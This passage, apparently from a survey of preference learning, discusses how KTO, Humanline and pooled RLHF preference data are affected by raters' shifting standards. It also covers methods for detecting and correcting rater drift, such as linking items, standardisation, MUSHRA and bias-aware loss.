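Developers still use KTO. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documents a ready-made implementation in a popular training library, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO to train models that write code.

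### Humanline and perceived probability

In prospect theory, people also distort probabilities, typically giving too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to moderate ones. KTO leaves out this distortion, on the grounds that people never see the full range of answers a model might give. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) adds it back to the training objective.

Their example is a gamble with a 60% chance of winning $50, a 20% chance of winning $100 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The chance of winning at least $50 is 80%, and the chance of winning $100 is 20%. If a person perceives these chances as 80% and 30%, the $100 prize gets a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the $50 prize gets 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 instead of 0.6.

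Liu and colleagues use this idea to explain why online training usually works better than offline training. In online training, the policy generates new answers throughout training, and a reward model or other checker scores them. Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, often from other models. They argue that the policy's new answers are closer to what people believe the policy can produce. They also prove that clipping, PPO's limit on changes in probability to keep training stable, is a special case of a procedure that imitates the human distortion.

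The "humanline" versions of DPO, KTO and other methods replace the reference model every k steps with the policy from the previous step. They also limit the ratio of the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or piece of a word), usually to between 0.22 and 4.48, before calculating the loss. In a test of following instructions, online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training, and the humanline versions closed the gap using the same offline data. This worked only when the starting model assigned a reasonably high probability to the offline answers.

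The psychological explanation has weaker support than the method. Most of the improvement came from replacing the reference model, and clipping closed the remaining gap. A reward model scored the training answers and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so human perception did not enter the experiment directly. The method also helped with mathematics problems, where the reward came from correctness and formatting. Liu and colleagues suggest that human perception may still matter there because the model reasons in human language, but better training stability or efficiency would also explain the result. They acknowledge that they assumed the probability curve from gambles about money applies to AI outputs and did not measure it.

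Their reason for replacing the reference model resembles the account of the virtual dog, in which the trainer's standard rises as the learner improves. But they chose k by testing which values trained well. In the instruction test, replacing the reference model at every step worked. In the mathematics test, this made training collapse, and values of k from 12 to 24 worked better. These values suit the training process, and there is no reason to expect a rater's standard to change on the same schedule.

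### The formula's reference point and the rater's

A rater who presses thumbs-down on the wine-stain answer may be comparing it with yesterday's answer, the advice on a cleaning website or what they expect a famous chatbot to know. KTO instead computes z₀ from the probabilities that two models give to some text, which the rater never sees. A strict rater and a generous rater who judge the same batch therefore have the same z₀.

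The wording of some papers makes the two kinds of reference point easy to confuse. In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) adapted human-aware losses to simulated control tasks, where labels mark short clips of behaviour as safe or unsafe. They define the reference point as the expected score of all the clips "that humans have encountered". In practice, they use two policies to calculate a score for each clip in a stored dataset, then average the scores. The calculation requires no record of who watched which clip, or in what order.

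KTO's good performance therefore isn't evidence that annotators judge by gains and losses. KTO can learn from labels that no annotator supplied, as in Wang and colleagues' study, where a label depended on whether the model's answer matched a known one. Even in the 2024 experiments, most of the data began as pairwise preferences, and Ethayarajh and colleagues labeled the chosen answers "desirable" and the rejected ones "undesirable". A fair answer that lost to an excellent one would have counted as undesirable, even if the annotator would not have given it a thumbs-down on its own.

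They also prove that a reference point can't be inferred from such preferences, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fix the zero of its scale. They describe the value function for money as "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text".

Finding the right function would require fitting a prospect-theory curve to people's judgements of AI outputs, and a search found no study that had done so. The closest study, *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), fitted such curves to choices made by nine language models. Prospect theory gave the best fit for eight of them, but their loss-aversion coefficients ranged only from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with an average of nearly 2 for people. Because these figures come from models' own choices, developers can't use them to infer how people rate a model's answers. A study of raters would need to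 vary their reference points and check whether the kink in the curve moved with them.

### When the threshold for "desirable" rises

Suppose that a rater marks an answer as desirable if its quality is above some threshold. In the first training round the threshold is 3. By the second round the model has improved, the rater has got used to better answers, and the threshold is 4. The rater judges two answers to the same prompt, one in each round:

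| Answer | Quality | Round | Threshold | Label | Effect of KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.2 | First | 3 | Desirable | Makes it more likely |
| B | 3.8 | Second | 4 | Undesirable | Makes it less likely |

If the developer trains on both labels, KTO promotes the worse answer and suppresses the better one.

Now suppose that both rounds include the same answer, with a quality of 3.5. It gets opposite labels, and with equal weights and the same z₀ its two losses add up to

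[1 − σ(u)] + [1 − σ(−u)] = 1

The total is 1 for any value of u, so the two labels cancel and the policy learns nothing from them. If the second round contributed more copies than the first, KTO would push the policy away from an answer whose quality hadn't changed.

The formula has no term for the rater's threshold, and z₀ can't replace it. A higher z₀ changes only how strongly each label affects the policy, so B's label still makes B less likely. The value of z₀ tends to rise as the policy moves away from the reference model, which may look like a rising standard, but if the developer starts the second round with a new reference model copied from the current policy, the true divergence returns to zero just when the rater's threshold has gone up. Changing λ_D and λ_U doesn't help either, because a positive weight can't turn an undesirable label into a desirable one.

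Ratings on a scale can cause the same trouble. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest treating scores above a cut-off as desirable and scores below it as undesirable. In Cooper and Yamagishi's listening tests, the synthetic voice's rating fell from 4.12 to about 2.84, so a cut-off of 3 would have changed its label from desirable to undesirable. A change of listeners may explain part of that fall.

We don't know how often this happens in real preference data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that working conditions may alter what annotators tolerate or reject. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That shows how much labels can depend on who gives them, but not that anyone's threshold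 moved over time. The virtual dog study is closer to the case in the table, because people on average rewarded a step after bad behaviour and punished the same step after good behaviour. If a developer had reduced those averages to binary labels, the step would have been labelled desirable in the first case and undesirable in the second.

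## Combining preference data from successive training rounds

Developers usually collect preferences in several rounds. In each round, people compare outputs from the current model, and developers train the next model on those comparisons. The combined data therefore contains judgements about models of very different quality, made by people who may have got used to better answers over time.

### How developers reuse old comparisons

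For Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Annotators wrote a prompt, read answers from two variants of the model, chose one and marked how much better it was. Meta needed new batches because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on outputs unlike those it was trained on, and each version of Llama 2 wrote somewhat different answers. Meta still trained the final reward model for helpfulness on all its helpfulness comparisons, including those from the old batches, mixed with safety comparisons and data from outside the company.

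For Llama 3 (2024), Meta ran six training rounds. It trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but used only the latest batches for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Meta explained that recent answers were closer to what the current model would write. DPO directly changes the probabilities of the answers in the data, so it gains little from answers the model no longer gives. A reward model has to score whatever the current model produces, and old answers can still help it recognise bad ones.

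Pooling data from all rounds is still common. In the procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the current policy generates two answers to a new prompt, a judge picks one, and the developer refits the reward model to every comparison since the first round. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Meta's chat apps. They trained each reward model on all the batches collected by then. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also trains a "gold" reward model on all the human-verified comparisons, and uses it to filter a much larger pool. A pair stays only if its label agrees with the gold model and with at least one other automated judge.

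### Three changes at once

Pooling old and new batches mixes at least three changes:

- The outputs are different, because a different model wrote them.
- The two outputs in a pair may be closer in quality, because the model no longer makes many of its worst mistakes.
- Raters' standards may have moved, so the same output or the same gap would get a different label.

Meta's records for Llama 2 show how hard these are to separate. Over the 14 batches, the share of pairs labelled "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, while the share labelled "significantly better" fell. Meta said this was because annotators found it harder to choose between two answers of similarly high quality.

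This is plausible, but stricter raters could have produced the same trend. Suppose four pairs have quality gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a rater uses the label "significantly better" for any gap above 2.5. Two of the four pairs get that label. None would get it if a better model halved all the gaps, or if the gaps stayed the same and the rater's threshold rose to 4.5, so we can't determine from the labels alone which happened.

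Meta also asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, and it hired more annotators over time. The average answer grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last.

Narrower gaps also make a reward model seem less accurate. On Meta's helpfulness test set, the final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of "better" pairs, 60.9% of "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of "negligibly better" pairs. If these labels make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of an early batch, the model's overall accuracy is about 70%. If a later batch has the reverse proportions, its accuracy is about 62%, although it is just as good at judging each kind of pair. A developer who saw only the overall figures might conclude that the raters had become inconsistent or that the reward model had got worse.

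### The margin term

Meta also used the strength labels in training. It trained Llama 2's reward models with the margin version of the usual penalty, which requires a larger gap between the two scores when the annotator's preference was stronger. Meta tried a small and a large set of margins for the helpfulness model:

| Label | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy with no margin | Accuracy with small margin | Accuracy with large margin |
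|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The margins helped a little, mostly on pairs with a clear winner. However, using them assumes that "significantly better" means the same in every batch. Suppose a rater would have called a pair "significantly better" in the first week but only "better" in the fourteenth, and the reward model currently scores the two answers 2 points apart. With the large margins, the loss is 1.31 under the early label and 0.69 under the later one. The early label also pushes the scores apart about one and a half times as hard. Both labels favor the same answer, so the change in label affects only how far apart the reward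 model scores the two answers. That gap matters when the policy is trained to balance reward against distance from its starting point.

Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 but still used the strength labels to filter the training data, keeping only pairs marked "better" or "significantly better". *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic did something similar in 2022, excluding comparisons with the weakest level of preference and giving the rest equal weight. If raters use the stronger labels less often in later rounds, a filter like this will discard more of the new pairs and leave old ones overrepresented in the pool.

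A developer can also estimate the strength of a preference without asking raters. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders. They took the average difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores as the preference's strength, and used it to set the margin. For about a quarter of the pairs in a public Anthropic dataset, the average was negative, so the models tended to favour the answer the annotator had rejected. GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest strength and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. This method doesn't rely on how raters use "significantly better", but if the comparisons come from several rounds, all ten models learn from the same mixture of standards.

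### Evidence that standards move

The direct test would be to give annotators in a late round some of the pairs from the first round. Because the outputs would be the same, any change in the labels would have to come from the annotators or their instructions. A search found no study that had people re-rate old language-model outputs in a later training round.

The closest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. On average, 17.1% of votes were "both are bad", but the share rose steadily for the same pairs of models:

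| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All votes on the same pair of models | 1.71 |
| The same, January to August 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Votes by the same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Votes by the same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
| First votes of new voters, by month of arrival | 1.25 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 |
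| Pairs of models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |

Individual voters became stricter, so a change in who was voting can't explain the whole rise. New voters also arrived with higher standards, perhaps because they had used better chatbots elsewhere. Seeing better models in one comparison didn't make a voter's next vote harsher. This suggests that people build up a standard over weeks or months, rather than judging each response against the last thing they read.

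Among votes for one model over the other, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, and the 95% interval for its total change ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points. Over the same months, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. A higher threshold should produce this pattern if it lowers the value of both answers equally.

The main weakness is that voters wrote new prompts each time. They may have asked harder questions as they learned what chatbots could do, and the same models would then have given worse answers. Controlling for language, length and several measures of difficulty lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, but the voting records contain no text, so Chen and colleagues couldn't check for subtler changes. They also can't tell whether voters raised their threshold or read more closely and noticed more flaws, though both have much the same effect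 on a developer's labels.

The flat share of wins is weaker evidence that people's preferences stayed the same. It combines results from many pairs of models, so opposite changes could cancel out. It also tracks only which model won, not which kind of answer voters preferred. If stronger and weaker models were equally likely to write shorter answers, voters could have come to prefer those answers without changing the overall result.

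Although paid annotators may keep their standards steadier than Arena's volunteers, who vote without guidelines, these data make it hard to assume that a label such as "acceptable" means the same thing a year later.

### Pooling scores

A simple formula shows what a moving standard does to pointwise ratings. Suppose that

score = 3 + quality − expectation

and that raters expect a quality of 4 in the first round and 7 in the second, because the model has improved by 3 points.

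| Round | Expectation | Quality of the outputs | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Second | 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4 |

The scores rank the outputs correctly within each round but not across rounds. The output of quality 5 gets a 4, while the output of quality 6 gets a 2. A reward model trained to predict these scores will learn to rate the worse output higher.

The error depends on how far expectations have risen. If they had risen by only 1 point, the outputs of quality 5 and 6 would both have scored 4. With a smaller rise, the better output would have scored higher, but by less than it should have.

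Pooling also makes quality seem to matter less than it does. Within each round, one extra point of quality adds one point to the score, but a straight line fitted to all six outputs rises by only 0.23 points per point of quality. A reward model trained on the pooled scores may therefore give little reward for the improvements between rounds, even though raters would have preferred the newer outputs if they had seen old and new together.

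The average score is 3 in both rounds, so it does not reflect the model's progress. Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would have beaten a typical model from May 2023 in about 78% of comparisons. But "both are bad" votes rose slightly, from 19.4% of all votes at the start of the period to 20.6% at the end.

### Pooling comparisons

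Pairwise comparisons avoid the error in the table, because a rater's higher expectations cancel out when they affect both outputs equally. But the labels don't show how outputs from one round compare with those from another.

Suppose that raters in the first round compare two answers to the wine-stain question, A and B, and prefer A. In the second round, other raters compare two newer answers, C and D, and prefer C. Nobody compares an old answer with a new one. The table gives three sets of Bradley–Terry scores:

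| A | B | C | D | Chance that A beats B | Chance that C beats D | Chance that D beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −3 | 73% | 73% | 2% |

All three make the same predictions about the comparisons that people made, so they fit the data equally well, but they differ on whether the worse of the new answers beats the better of the old ones. Adding any constant to every second-round score leaves the fit unchanged, because the constant cancels in each comparison. The data therefore don't identify the offset between the rounds.

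An unidentified offset is often harmless. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so the data don't determine the offset between prompts either. This does no harm because the policy never has to choose between an answer about wine stains and an answer about tax. But an error in the offset between rounds can change what the policy learns to write, because it does have to choose between the old and new styles when answering the wine-stain question.

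A reward model scores any text it receives, so it must set some offset between the scores of old and new answers. The offset comes from applying what the model learned within each round to the features that old and new answers share. If raters in both rounds preferred answers that mentioned testing the detergent on a hidden patch, and new answers mention it more often, the model will score the new answers higher on average, which is the right direction for the offset.

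Extrapolating from earlier rounds can be badly wrong. Suppose that first-round answers are between 100 and 200 words long, and each extra 100 words is worth one point because the longer answers include steps that the shorter ones leave out. Second-round answers are all about 450 words long, so comparisons between them provide no evidence about the effect of length. If the reward model extends the earlier pattern in a straight line, it will give a 450-word answer 3 points more than a 150-word answer. Raters might have considered most of the extra words padding, but they never compared a 450-word answer with a shorter one.

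A feature that appears in every new answer and no old one is even harder to judge. If all second-round answers open with a summary, no comparison shows whether raters like summaries. How the reward model scores summaries will then depend on its earlier training or on chance.

Comparisons between old and new outputs solve much of this problem, and Meta collected some for Llama 2. During the next stage of annotation, Meta sampled answers from both the new version and the previous one to check that the new version hadn't got worse. Unlike comparisons within a single version, these comparisons give information about the offset.

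This links each version to the next, but errors build up along the chain. If the errors in the links are independent and typically 0.1 points each, the estimated difference between the first and fifth versions, four links apart, will typically be off by 0.2 points. A few direct comparisons between the first and last versions would help reduce this error. A developer could also have raters score some of the same outputs in every round.

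Such links work less well if raters have changed which qualities they prefer, as they might after a switch from a cautious model to a bold one. Raters in different rounds may then make opposite choices between the same two answers, and no single offset can reconcile those choices.

### Keeping or discarding old data

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) provides the clearest experimental evidence for keeping old comparisons. The researchers took a small language model through four rounds of training, with the reward model learning from the preference data of every round, of the latest round only, or from a sample of all the rounds that was no larger than one round. Using all the data gave the best results. The sample did only slightly better than the latest round alone, so most of the benefit seems to have come from having more data rather than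 from including old outputs.

In this experiment, a larger reward model supplied all the labels in place of human raters. It applied the same standard in every round, so the experiment shows how changes in the outputs affect pooling, but not what happens when raters change.

Nie and colleagues used human annotators, who compared replies to existing conversations from late 2024. The table gives the accuracy of four of their reward models, each trained on all the data up to the month shown.

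| Trained on data up to | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model did much worse on batches it hadn't yet been trained on. Differences in the conversations and replies could explain this, as could a change in what annotators preferred. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 62% after a delay of only a month, which supports collecting new data regularly.

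However, the old and new data didn't seem to conflict. The December model was slightly more accurate on September's pairs than the September model had been. If annotators had reversed many of their preferences, learning from later batches should have made the model worse at predicting earlier ones. Nie and colleagues attribute the agreement to their annotation guidelines, which they kept as consistent as they could. The 70-billion-parameter reward model may instead have learned to recognise each batch by its style and apply a different rule to each.

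Meta had a similar experience with Llama 2. It began with outside datasets, including votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and kept them because it saw no sign that they made the reward model worse at judging Llama 2's answers. Since outside judgements of text that Llama 2 didn't write did no visible harm, two-month-old judgements from Meta's own annotators seem unlikely to do much. But Meta gave no figures for this comparison.

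These results also share a limitation, because developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on pairs that a rater judged together. An offset between rounds cancels in such pairs, so a reward model can be accurate on every batch and still score old outputs too high or too low relative to new ones.

The argument for discounting old data is strongest when preferences themselves change. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the reward depend on time and multiply the training penalty for each comparison by

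γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time of the comparison, T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest comparisons have a weight of 1. If γ is 0.9 and there are 14 weekly batches, the oldest has a weight of about 0.25. Training with these weights worked better than standard DPO when preferences drifted, and about as well when they didn't. But the researchers created the drift themselves, for example by switching from one reward model to another as the source of the labels. If raters' expectations rise without changing which answer they prefer, the old labels are still correct and discounting them only wastes data.

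Old labels that no longer match people's preferences may do less damage than expected. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly reversed 30% of the labels in four preference datasets. The resulting reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved closer to 50%. The Bradley–Terry model explains why. If raters choose A over B 88% of the time, reversing 30% of the labels lowers this to 65%, so A still scores higher, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 2 points to about 0.6.

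A real change in standards would reverse labels for certain kinds of answer, such as long or cautious ones, rather than at random, so the reward model could learn the outdated preference as a rule. Shen and colleagues also found that 10,000 comparisons from one dataset outperformed 140,000 from another on a general test of reward models. A large stock of old comparisons can therefore be less useful than a small, relevant new batch.

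Developers can weight or filter individual comparisons instead of keeping or discarding whole batches. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) tests ways of weighting training examples differently, using reward models and real human preferences. With a recent batch as the target, such a method might pick out the old comparisons that are still useful. The filter in *Skywork-Reward-V2* does something similar, but its gold model is trained on all the comparisons verified so far. If people's preferences had changed during that time, the filter would apply a mixture of old and new preferences.

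For pairwise data, the evidence favours Llama 3's approach of using old comparisons for the reward model and recent ones for updating the policy directly, provided that some comparisons connect the rounds. Pooling scores or thumbs-up labels across rounds is much riskier, because a change in raters' expectations alone can put outputs in the wrong order.

Old comparisons also cause problems when the developer changes the standard on purpose. Nie and colleagues adjusted their annotation guidelines after one version of their chat model used too many emojis. Any earlier comparisons in which annotators preferred the reply with more emojis would then teach the reward model a preference that the developers no longer wanted, even if the annotators' tastes had not changed.

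## How shifting standards are detected and corrected

When scores fall between two rounds, the outputs may have got worse or the raters may have got stricter. To correct for stricter raters, a developer needs to know what made them stricter, because most remedies work on only one kind of influence. Some remedies remove real progress from the scores along with the bias.

### Random order

If every rater sees the outputs in a separate random order, each output is equally likely to follow a good one or a bad one. Suppose the preceding output shifts each rating up or down by 0.2 points. With separate orders, the average of 25 raters is typically off by 0.04 points. If all 25 see the same order, the error stays at 0.2.

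A developer comparing several models can give each rater a random mix of outputs from all of them, so that no model benefits from appearing among weaker ones. This shuffling doesn't remove range effects, and it isn't possible across training rounds, because the second round's outputs don't exist yet when people rate the first.

Random order also does little to correct order bias in a contest that happens only once. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (Wang and Pananjady, 2022) cites evidence that performing one place later in a figure skating competition raises a skater's final percentile by 2% on average. Drawing lots gives every skater the same chance of a good position, but those who draw early positions are still at a disadvantage.

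### Correcting a sequence afterwards

Wang and Pananjady try to recover the true order from the scores. They assume that a judge scores each performance by its rank among those seen so far, and is cautious about extreme scores early on. In a simple version of this idea,

score = rank so far / (position + 1)

where the rank counts up from the worst. The first performer always gets 0.5, however good the performance. Here is an invented contest with four performers:

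| Position | True quality | Rank so far | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 |
| Second | 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.33 |
| Third | 5 | 2 of 3 | 0.50 |
| Fourth | 7 | 3 of 4 | 0.60 |

The fourth performer has the highest score, although the first was the best. To correct this, an analyst can multiply each score by the performer's position plus one, which recovers their rank among those seen so far. The analyst can then build the full order one performer at a time. The second goes below the first, the third between those two, and the fourth just below the first, which leaves the first performer on top.

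Real scores are noisy, so Wang and Pananjady's algorithm looks for the order that fits them best. In simulations and on crowdsourced ratings, it often did better than ranking by score. But it recovers only the order within one sequence, so it can't compare outputs from different rounds.

An analyst can also correct individual ratings with a regression like the one Huang and colleagues fitted to ratings of faces. If contrast with an excellent answer lowered the next rating by 0.4 points and the pull of the earlier score raised it by 0.2, a fair answer rated 2.8 has a corrected score of 3.

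This calculation requires an independent measure of the previous answer's quality, such as other people's ratings. In *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies*, Mozer, Pashler and colleagues (2010) instead infer the whole series of impressions from the series of ratings. They consider people "incapable of using an absolute rating scale", but think that recent experience affects ratings predictably enough for the effect to be removed. They tested this on estimates of length, where they knew the right answers, and reduced people's errors by more than 20%. The quality of a chatbot's answer has no objective measure, so it would be harder to check whether a correction had worked.

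### Standardising the scores

A common way to compare batches is to standardise the scores in each one, by subtracting the batch's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Every batch then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes any difference in strictness between batches, but also any difference in quality.

Suppose that raters use a ten-point scale and are one point stricter in the second round, while the model has improved by three points:

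| Round | True quality | Scores | Standardised scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | −1, 0, +1 |
| Second | 5, 7, 9 | 4, 6, 8 | −1, 0, +1 |

The raw scores are slightly wrong, since an old output of quality 6 and a new one of quality 7 both get a 6. Standardising makes this worse by putting the old output a point ahead. It also gives the new output of quality 9 the same score as the old output of quality 6. Standardising removes the 2-point rise in the average score, so the scores no longer show that the model improved.

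Mittag and colleagues similarly warn that standardising scores can increase the bias between two listening tests if the tests cover different ranges of distortion. Standardising is safer when the batches are equally good on average, as when a developer randomly assigns the outputs of one round to raters.

Correcting each rater separately is limited because it adjusts all of a rater's scores by the same amount. *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction* (Akrami and Gamper, 2022) compares each listener's scores with other listeners' average scores for the same recordings. If a listener scores recordings 0.5 points lower than other people do, the correction adds 0.5 to all of that listener's ratings. Because the comparison uses the same recordings, a listener who happens to get poor ones isn't mistaken for a harsh rater.

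Akrami and Gamper trained a model to predict speech quality, once with the original training scores and once after correcting some of them. The correlation between its predictions and listeners' scores rose only from 0.756 to 0.759. They knew who had rated the recordings for only a small part of the training data, so a fuller correction might have helped more. This method also can't detect a change that affects everyone. If all the listeners become one point stricter, they still agree with one another, so the correction leaves their scores unchanged.

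### Linking items

To tell whether ratings fell because raters became stricter or because outputs got worse, a developer can have people rate some of the same outputs, called linking items, in every round.

Suppose three linking items scored 4, 3 and 2 in the first round and 3.2, 2.4 and 1.6 in the second. Each first-round score is 1.25 times the second-round score, so a new output that scores 3.0 in the second round would have scored about 3.75 (3.0 × 1.25) in the first. The developer doesn't need to know whether the range of the batch, higher expectations or a change of staff lowered the scores, as long as the cause affected the linking items and the new outputs in the same way.

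One linking item isn't enough to choose the right correction. If its score fell from 4 to 3.2, the raters might have taken 0.8 points off every score or multiplied every score by 0.8. A new output that scores 1.0 would have a corrected score of 1.8 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. With several linking items of different quality, the developer can see which correction fits, or fit a straight line that allows for both.

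The linking items should also cover the range of the new outputs. A new output that scores 4.5 would be corrected to 5.6, which is above the top of a five-point scale. That could be a fair estimate for an output better than any in the first round. But the best linking item scored only 3.2 in the second round, so the linking items can't confirm that the same factor applies to higher scores.

If the three items had instead scored 2.4, 3.2 and 1.6 in the second round, the first two would have swapped ranks. If many raters agreed on the new order, that would suggest that preferences had changed, and the developer would have to decide whose preferences to use.

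Linking items can help with thumbs-up buttons too. Suppose that the chance of a thumbs-up is σ(quality − threshold), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If 73% of raters liked an old answer in the first round and 50% like it in the second, the threshold has risen by 1. A new answer that 50% of raters like in the second round would therefore have been liked by 73% in the first. A model that learns a separate threshold for each round could account for this shift, instead of treating a thumbs-down as the same judgement in both rounds.

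### Old systems in new tests

In 2009, the organisers of the Blizzard Challenge used something like linking items by entering three systems from earlier years alongside the 19 new ones. In *The Blizzard Challenge 2009*, King and Karaiskos (2009) suggest that a system's rank relative to these three might be comparable across years. They advise against comparing the scores themselves, because the listeners and sentences also changed.

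They kept the results of a team that asked to withdraw after the listening test, because its system was part of the range that listeners had heard and the other scores could be interpreted only alongside it. King and Karaiskos also point out that recordings of a real person can fix the top of the scale, but only the other systems in the test calibrate the rest.

Other speech researchers have included the same kinds of distortion, at the same levels, in every test. According to Mittag and colleagues, these common conditions typically make up 20% of the conditions and cover the whole range of quality. Researchers use them to convert scores from one test to another, much as in the example with the factor of 1.25.

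This practice has become less common. Pieper and Voran (2024) explain in *AlignNet* that many experiments used to include speech with a standard, adjustable kind of noise. The flaws in modern systems sound very different from that noise, so it is less useful as a reference. Each shared condition also takes up space in the test. Developers who reuse chatbot answers as linking items could have the same problems, because raters might notice an answer's outdated style and judge it differently.

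### Choosing what to rate again

Educational testers have long re-rated old work to check for rater drift, a change in strictness over time. When they reuse an essay question, they often have the new raters score some responses from the earlier occasion. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that the choice of responses to rescore can make drift appear when there is none.

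In one example, the only possible scores are 1 and 2, and scoring is so unreliable that a response scored a second time is equally likely to get either, whatever it got the first time.

| Responses chosen for rescoring | First average | Second average | How the new raters seem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with a 1, 50 with a 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Unchanged |
| 10 with a 1, 90 with a 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Stricter |
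| 80 with a 1, 20 with a 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | More generous |

The raters are the same in all three cases. Some responses scored high the first time by luck, and many of these end up in any selection of high scorers. A developer who used only past high scorers as linking items would therefore tend to find that raters had become stricter, and would correct the new scores too much.

Donoghue and Sgammato's solution requires a second set of scores from the first occasion. They take the responses that one rater originally gave a 2 and see how another rater scored them at the time. They compare this with how later raters scored responses that originally got a 2. Luck affects both comparisons in the same way, so any difference between them suggests drift. In simulations, this method detected drift well and seldom raised false alarms, while the usual comparison of averages didn't work.

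### A reference in every comparison

Researchers can also try to keep the scale from shifting by giving listeners fixed examples, instead of converting scores afterwards. In MUSHRA ("multiple stimuli with hidden reference and anchor"), listeners hear several versions of a sentence side by side and rate each from 0 to 100. They also hear a labelled high-quality reference, usually a human recording. The versions they rate include an unlabelled copy of this recording (the hidden reference) and a deliberately poor sample (the anchor). The standard rules exclude any listener who rates the hidden reference below 90 in more than 15% of cases.

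These examples don't stop ratings from shifting. In 2007 Sławomir Zieliński and colleagues found that scores in MUSHRA tests could shift by up to 20%, apparently because of the range and spacing of quality among the other samples. The reference and the poor sample may fix the two ends of the scale, but listeners still have to decide where to place the other samples between them.

The reference can also introduce its own bias. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) compared MUSHRA scores for synthetic speech in Hindi and Tamil with pairwise test results. In Tamil, the best system scored 71 and the hidden human recording scored 85. But other listeners who compared the two directly, without knowing which was which, slightly preferred the synthetic voice, by 0.24 on a scale from −3 to +3. In Hindi, the best system scored 16 points below the human recording in the MUSHRA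 test but almost matched it in the pairwise test.

Varadhan and colleagues suspect that listeners marked down good synthetic speech for differing from the labelled recording, for example by stressing different words. They propose a version of the test that doesn't tell listeners which recording is the reference. Raters who judge chatbot answers beside a model answer might make the same mistake, since a good reply about the wine stain needn't include the same steps.

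Choosing the poor sample can be difficult too. In the Tamil test it scored low, at 20, as intended, but in the Hindi test it scored 71, higher than all three synthetic voices, so it can't have shown listeners where the bottom of the scale was.

### Bias-aware loss

Researchers often have to combine old listening tests that share no samples. Mittag and colleagues designed a training method for this, bias-aware loss, which estimates how each test's scale differs while a neural network learns to predict scores from recordings.

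Ordinary training minimises the average of

(listeners' score − prediction)²

Bias-aware loss replaces this with

[listeners' score − (b₀ + b₁ × prediction)]²

where b₀ and b₁ are numbers that describe the scale of one listening test. For example, suppose that listeners in a harsh test give a recording 2.4 and the network predicts 3. If that test has b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 0.8, the converted prediction is also 2.4, so the error is zero and the network isn't pushed to lower its prediction.

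Nobody knows b₀ and b₁ beforehand, so the method estimates them during training:

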